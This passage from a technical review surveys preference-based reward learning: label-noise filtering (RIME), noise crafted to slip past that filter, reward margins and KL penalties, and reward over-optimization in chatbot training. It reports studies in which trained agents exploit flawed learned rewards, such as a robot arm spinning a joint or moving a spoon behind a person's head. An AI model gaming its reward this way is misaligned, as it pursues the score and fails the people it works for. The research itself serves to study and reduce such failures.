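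STAR's lead over other methods when labels are correct may also not predict how well it handles wrong labels. SURF, MRN and another method, RUNE, were all designed to improve on PEBBLE when labels are scarce. Averaged over five error rates up to 30%, PEBBLE beat all three on each of the six tasks that Cheng and colleagues tried. On Walker Walk, its average return was 692, compared with 211 for SURF. Getting more out of each label seems to make a method more sensitive to wrong ones.

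### How RIME filters labels

RIME, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, uses the reward model's own predictions to judge the labels. If the model gives the recorded choice a low probability, the loss for that pair is high and the label becomes suspect. The researchers derive a threshold by assuming that the loss never exceeds ρ on a correctly labelled pair. The model must then give the correct choice a probability of at least e^(−ρ). If someone reverses the label, the loss on that pair is at least

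−log(1 − e^(−ρ)), or roughly −log ρ + ρ/2.

With ρ at 0.1, a wrong label has a loss of at least 2.35, far above that of any correct label. In practice, RIME sets ρ to the highest loss among the pairs it accepted as correctly labelled in the previous round. Because the agent's changing behaviour keeps producing unfamiliar pairs, RIME adds a tolerance that depends on how much the losses vary. The tolerance shrinks as training proceeds.

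RIME trains on pairs below the threshold and sets aside those above it. If the model gives a label less than the 1-in-1,000 probability mentioned earlier, however, RIME reverses the label and trains on the pair. Before any labels arrive, it also pretrains the reward model to predict the exploration bonus that PEBBLE uses. The filter relies on the model's predictions, so it needs a reasonable model to begin with. On Walker Walk with 30% of labels wrong, the filter raised the return from 431 to only 457 without this pretraining, but to 741 with it.

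Besides making these reversals rare, a margin cap would weaken the filter. Suppose a capped model has learned every pair perfectly and gives each correct choice a probability of 0.95. The loss on correct labels is 0.05, and the filter's threshold is 3.0 before the tolerance is added. A wrong label has a loss of −log 0.05, which is also 3.0, so it passes as trustworthy with any tolerance. Without a cap, the model's confidence on correct pairs can keep growing, which moves the losses on correct and wrong labels further apart.

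The filter also worked in a small test with people. Five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a hopping robot that was supposed to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their 100 labels contradicted a reward function that experts had designed for the task. The robot trained with RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE.

### Mistakes near the decision boundary

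People presumably make more mistakes when two segments look alike, a pattern that random reversals don't capture. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with mistakes that depend on the pair. In what they call margin-dependent noise, the software reverses the labels of the pairs with the smallest learned gaps. The table gives RIME's average return over five runs under random and margin-dependent noise, with the same share of wrong labels.

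| Task | Type of mistake | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | Random | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| | Near the boundary | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |
| Cheetah Run | Random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| | Near the boundary | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Quadruped Walk | Random | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
| | Near the boundary | 460 | 340 | 195 | 120 |

On Cheetah Run, mistakes near the boundary are much more harmful than random ones, and with 40% of them the agent learns nothing. The difference at 30% is more than four times its standard error. On Walker Walk, mistakes near the boundary seem less harmful than random ones at rates up to 30%, but those differences could be due to chance.

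RIME's filter fails here because the losses no longer separate correct labels from wrong ones. If the learned gap is 0.1, a correct label has a loss of 0.64 and a wrong one 0.74. The theorem behind the threshold doesn't help either, because if correct labels can have a loss as high as 0.69, as on a tied pair, its minimum loss for wrong labels is also 0.69.

Li and colleagues also designed noise to get past the filter. They reversed the labels for which the wrong answer would have the lowest loss, which requires knowing the right answer. With 30% of the labels reversed this way, RIME's return on Quadruped Walk fell to 85, compared with 313 for random mistakes. On Walker Walk, however, its return was 550, compared with 363 for random mistakes, so knowing the filter's rule was apparently not enough to defeat it on every task.

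Other versions reversed labels for pairs of segments that were close together in the simulator's measurements, pairs that differed greatly in the force applied to the joints, or pairs that combined these traits with a small learned gap. Across all eight types of mistake and the three tasks, RIME did worse than with random mistakes in 20 of 24 comparisons at 10% noise, 11 at 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. Structured mistakes are therefore usually harder for RIME, but less consistently than the 10% result suggests.

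RIME's filter sometimes gave worse results than no filter. Li and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, and RIME was not the best method in 94% of the settings on Cheetah Run, 63% on Walker Walk and 56% on Quadruped Walk. SURF was often the weakest, possibly because it generates extra labels from its own reward model, which multiplies the errors. The researchers could not test TREND, another method for noisy labels, because its code was unavailable. TREND trains three reward models that select apparently clean labels for one another. It can handle up to 40% random label errors, but it also needs demonstrations of the task.

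These results may not apply to people. Early in training, a pair's learned gap may be small only because the reward model has not yet learned an obvious difference. Li and colleagues' software would reverse the label on such a pair, whereas a person would probably label it correctly.

Their experiment with AI labellers gives some idea of how more natural mistakes affect training. They asked vision-language models of three sizes to compare images from CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task. The smallest model chose wrongly 45.8% of the time, mostly when the images were similar. An agent trained on its labels still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for one trained on labels with the same share of random mistakes. The two larger models made far fewer mistakes, and random mistakes did less harm than theirs, although those results come from single runs.

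### What a margin does to close calls

Margin-dependent noise corrupts the labels of the same pairs that get a stronger gradient under Qin and colleagues' rule. A constant minimum margin of 1 is also risky because it increases the gradient by almost half when the gap is zero. PMR reduces that gradient by only a tenth, so it offers little protection.

A target based on strength ratings, like the one Kim and colleagues used, could give more protection against wrong labels. With a target gap of 0.5, the push at a gap of zero falls to 0.12, so a reversed label has about a quarter of its usual effect. This works only if the ratings are more reliable than the choices, which is possible because a labeller who can't tell which segment is better may still notice that the two are close.

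Allowing ties is a simpler form of the same protection. Cheng and colleagues included a scripted teacher that called two segments equal when their true returns were close. Compared with a teacher that always picked the correct winner, this teacher raised PEBBLE's average return from 877 to 931 on Walker Walk and from 620 to 743 on Quadruped Walk. On Hammer, the success rate rose from 37% to 53%. Over five runs, only the improvement on Walker Walk is clearly larger than chance would explain, but giving up the correct labels on close pairs did no visible harm on any of the tasks.

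## Does a reward model trained with a margin produce a better policy?

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions or, for a chatbot, responses. A reward model that ranks almost every labelled pair correctly can still train a bad policy. Training takes the agent into situations that no labelled pair covered. The agent also responds to how much higher one reward is than another, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure. A cap or minimum on the margin changes these differences, so it can affect the policy even if every ranking stays the same.

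### High accuracy, poor behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on someone's arm. The researchers added varying amounts of noise to an expert's behaviour to produce good and bad attempts, then labelled pairs of attempts using the true reward. They trained agents for a million iterations on either the learned or the true reward, with three runs of each.

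| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On the reaching task, the policy that failed had an average learned reward of 45.0, while the policy trained on the true reward succeeded with an average of only 3.4. The agents therefore did not fail for lack of training.

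In the reaching task, the reward model's output rose with the speed of one joint, which is unrelated to reaching the target, so the agent folded its arm and spun very fast. In the feeding task, most of the labelled attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a signed difference in position instead of a distance. The robot could then get a higher reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

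These experiments used the ordinary loss, and a margin would not necessarily have helped. In the earlier example with unequal pairs, the cap gave the nuisance feature a weight of 2.21, so an agent that raised that feature by 20 would collect 44 points of worthless reward. With the equal pairs, the cap gave the feature no weight, so the agent would gain nothing by raising it. In either case, the cap sets a target only for labelled pairs and does not limit the reward for unfamiliar behaviour. Bai and colleagues' control experiments do limit it, by keeping each step's reward between −1 and 1.

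Tien and colleagues also found that accuracy on validation pairs was not strongly correlated with the agent's performance, and that raising accuracy sometimes made the agent worse. The accuracy gains of a point or so in many margin comparisons are therefore weak evidence that a margin produces a better policy.

### Training a new agent on the finished reward

In PbRL for control, the agent and the reward model usually learn together, so a good final agent doesn't prove that the final reward model could train a new agent. McKinney, Duan and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the learned reward and training new agents on it from scratch.

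One experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, varied how long the original agent trained during reward learning while keeping the number of labelled comparisons fixed. The total training budgets included 1 million and 8 million time steps. Each budget had ten reward-learning runs, and five new agents were trained on each learned reward. Longer training improved the original agent's performance but reduced that of the new agents.

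The researchers attribute this to a better agent producing mostly good behaviour to compare. In the 8-million-step data they examined, the segments were concentrated at high true rewards, whereas the 1-million-step data covered the whole range. A new agent starts with random movements, so a reward model trained on few bad segments guides it poorly.

In a simpler environment, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two connected rooms, so the labelled segments seldom covered the other room. Some reward networks gave spuriously high rewards there. Some new agents trained on a single network did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because averaging reduced the spuriously high rewards.

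STAR's online returns come from agents trained alongside their reward models, so they don't show whether a cap makes the reward itself more reusable. A fairly direct test would be to freeze capped and uncapped reward models and train new agents on each.

### A hidden change of scale

If an agent only maximizes expected reward, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant makes no difference to which policy is best, because every policy's total changes by the same factor. Chatbot training usually adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the objective as

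expected reward − λ × KL,

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of responses has moved and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If c multiplies every reward, the objective becomes

c × expected reward − λ × KL = c × (expected reward − (λ/c) × KL).

The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the results to add up to one. Doubling the rewards therefore has the same effect on this policy as halving λ.

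A cap shrinks reward gaps, which partly acts like a stronger penalty, while a minimum margin partly acts like a weaker one. The next table uses the gap each loss would learn from unlimited comparisons of two responses. The actual λ is 1, and the equivalent penalty is the λ that would produce the same policy from the true gap.

| True gap | Gap under PMR, ε = 0.05 | Equivalent penalty | Gap with minimum margin of 1 | Equivalent penalty |
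|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 2.82 | 1.77 | 5.99 | 0.83 |

No single adjustment of λ would undo either change for both gaps, but tuning λ separately for each reward model would remove much of the difference. In a comparison at one fixed λ, a change in the penalty can look like a better reward. The choice of λ matters because, as Lambert notes, most reward models have no regularization beyond the standard loss, which leaves much of the regularization to the KL penalty.

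Control tasks can have the same problem, as with STAR's policy penalty. SAC also adds a bonus for varied actions, so smaller rewards make the agent behave more randomly unless the software adjusts the bonus automatically.

### Why accurate rewards can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues study how fast a policy improves, focusing on the variance of the reward for a given prompt. This variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses sampled independently from the policy. Policy-gradient training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same reward, the training signal is weak, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

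They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Halving every gap divides the variance by four and raises this minimum time by a factor of about 1.6. A second theorem shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, yet fast with an almost completely inaccurate one, provided the inaccurate model scores one good response much higher than all the others. This theorem assumes that the policy has a separate parameter for every possible response, which no real language model does.

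The researchers used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of training pairs that came from the chatbot's own responses. They also made a reward that ranked all responses correctly but barely separated their scores on half the prompts, by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on those prompts. All rewards were on a common scale.

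| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the chatbot's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

A chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters improved much more slowly when trained on the shrunk reward than on less accurate rewards. For roughly the first pass through the prompts, a learned reward worked better than the true reward. But with longer training, the true score levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and could start to fall.

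Halfway through the first pass, the correlation between variance and true improvement was 0.83, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the chatbot's own responses. Both figures come from only a handful of reward models. In follow-up experiments with a smaller chatbot, the correlation with variance fell to between 0.26 and 0.41, so variance predicts improvement much less reliably than the first result suggests.

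Wide separation between scores is also harmful if the reward model ranks responses poorly. Among four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance. Training the larger chatbot against it raised the reward model's score by 0.583, but the true score by only 0.094. Training the same chatbot against GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had nearly the same variance and better accuracy, raised the reward model's score by 0.288 and the true score by 0.167.

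### Does normalization remove the conflict?

These results seem to favour a minimum margin over a cap. Razin and colleagues suggest encouraging larger margins during reward-model training but didn't test the idea. They did try multiplying the rewards by a constant, which left the trends unchanged. One likely reason is that their optimizer, Adam, largely compensates for the size of the gradient. They warn that when the variance is low, noise can dominate the estimated gradient, and scaling up the rewards amplifies that noise too.

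Rewards were normalized by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation across 5,000 sampled responses, ten to each of 500 prompts. This removes any uniform shrinkage, so a cap that only halved every reward would not affect the policy.

A cap shrinks wide reward gaps more than narrow ones. Suppose a chatbot has two equally likely responses to each of two prompts, with a true reward gap of 1 on the close prompt and 5 on the clear one, and the same average reward on both. Without normalization, PMR lowers the reward variance on both prompts. After normalization, the variance on the close prompt is 0.08 under the ordinary loss, 0.18 under PMR and 0.14 with a minimum margin of 1. PMR therefore gives the close prompt more influence than either alternative does, and the clear prompt less. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the close prompt's ranking can be trusted.

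So normalization removes the simplest version of the conflict, but it can't restore distinctions that a cap has erased. If a capped model gives ten good responses almost the same score, dividing by a small number enlarges the errors along with any real differences that remain.

In some tasks, the agent may not need accurate gap sizes. *Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers recorded behaviour in which no state-action pair appears twice. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the ordinary loss is lowest when every step of a preferred trajectory gets 1 and every step of a rejected one gets −1. Agents trained offline on these crude labels often did about as well as agents trained on the true rewards.

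For segments of 50 steps, labels of 1 and −1 produce the largest possible gap, 100, for every pair. PMR could reach its target gap of 2.94 by shrinking these labels to about 0.03 and −0.03. In this special case, capping the gap that way only changes the scale of the rewards, so any agent that normalizes its rewards would treat the two sets of labels identically.

### Wider gaps from the choice of pairs

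As noted earlier, designers can also widen gaps without touching the loss, by taking the best of N samples as the preferred response. If the rejected response is a separate random sample, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* shows that the ordinary loss recovers a reward equal to the logarithm of

probability under best-of-N sampling / original probability,

plus a constant for each prompt. Gaps under this reward grow linearly with N, apart from a bounded term.

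If the original chatbot generated the samples and λ is 1, the KL-penalized policy for this reward multiplies the chatbot's probabilities by e^(reward), which gives exactly the best-of-N distribution. With a large range of possible responses, going from N = 8 to N = 15 doubles every gap in reward, which has the same effect as halving λ with N at 8. Either change raises the share of original samples that the average response beats from 89% to 94%. Changing N therefore changes the effective penalty, as changing the loss does.

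The drawback of the wider gaps is that, as N grows, nearly every comparison involves one of the very best responses, so the data contain few comparisons among the middling ones. The bounds on how well the comparisons cover the test pairs shrink exponentially with N, apart from a residual term in the upper bound.

In synthetic tests with 20 random seeds, a larger N gave better accuracy when comparisons were few. From 8,192 comparisons onwards, N = 2 did at least as well as the larger values, and at 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to 10%. On UltraFeedback prompts, a small N never overtook a large one. In that setting, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2, which needed four times as many labels but half as many generated responses.

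When labels are scarce, this justifies widening gaps better than a fixed margin in the loss does, because the extra signal comes from the comparisons themselves. But Pukdee and colleagues measured accuracy, so the effect on policies remains open.

### Over-optimization as the margin changes

Over-optimization occurs when training keeps raising the learned reward while true performance stalls or falls. Researchers usually measure it with a "gold" reward model, a separate model that stands in for the true reward and labels the training pairs.

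Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested a minimum margin in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They trained reward models on 20,000 pairs and used each to pick the best of up to 405 responses to a prompt. With the ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model, the gold score of the chosen responses eventually dropped as the number of candidates grew, while the reward model's own score kept rising. The researchers report that the margin made the reward model more robust, but less so than their own method, which preserves the model's ability to generate text. In PPO training, the gold scores of the baseline methods began to fall early.

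Their accuracy results gave no reason to expect a benefit from the margin. With 40,000 training pairs, the margin lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 68.2 to 62.8, while label smoothing raised it to 72.1. The smaller model in the same study showed the reverse (see the earlier comparison with APLOT's results), so neither change to the loss helped consistently.

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces over-optimization to the reward model's last internal layer, whose values are multiplied by a set of weights to get a score. The ordinary loss keeps widening the gaps between scores partly by making these values larger for some responses than others, which can lead to extreme scores on unfamiliar text. A version of the loss that should strengthen this effect was consistently less accurate than the ordinary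 one. A hinge loss, which stops widening a gap once it is large enough, sometimes did better on responses from language models absent from the training data.

Hong and colleagues' own method penalizes the reward model when the scores in a batch don't add up to zero, which discourages extreme scores without setting a target for each pair. In a test with a gold reward, a chatbot trained on the ordinary reward model stopped improving halfway through, while one trained on the regularized model kept improving. In a larger comparison, the two reward models had almost the same overall accuracy on RM-Bench (70.1% and 70.2%), but the chatbot trained on the regularized one gave answers that were 39% shorter and had a slightly higher win rate after correction for length (9.0% versus 8.4%). Hong and colleagues didn't train chatbots on the hinge model, so these results support restraining extreme scores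 in general more than any particular margin.

Methods that train the chatbot directly on comparisons have varied the margin more systematically. One of them, SimPO, computes an implicit reward from the probability the chatbot assigns to a response, then subtracts a constant margin from the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) used SimPO with several margins and learning rates to train a 1-billion-parameter chatbot to summarize text, and found that larger margins made over-optimization worse. The paper argues that stronger models are less prone to this and can benefit from a suitable margin.

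*RePO* (2025) reports tests of six margins from 0 to 1 on chatbots with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Its loss ignores pairs whose gap already exceeds the margin, so a larger margin keeps more pairs in training and the average gap continues to grow. As the gap widened, performance as judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell. This is the clearest evidence that an intermediate gap can be best, but the gap here belongs to the chatbot itself, so widening it changes the chatbot's behaviour immediately. A separate reward model's gaps affect behaviour only through later training, where normalization and λ can offset them.

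A designer can also apply the cap after reward learning. The method in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces a response's score with the Bradley-Terry probability that it beats a reference response:

new reward = σ(score − reference score).

The reward always lies between 0 and 1, and the paper attributes the method's stable training to this bound. Raising a response's lead over the reference from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, but raising it from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.01. With a KL penalty, there is then little benefit in moving the chatbot far from the original model to reach an extreme score.

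Unlike PMR, this limit covers every response the chatbot might produce, including those unlike anything in the labelled data. It leaves each prompt's ranking unchanged, so an overrated response can still come first, but the extra reward it gets is limited. The limit has the drawback Razin and colleagues describe. Once most responses score well above the reference, their rewards barely differ and learning slows, whether the high scores are errors or real improvements.
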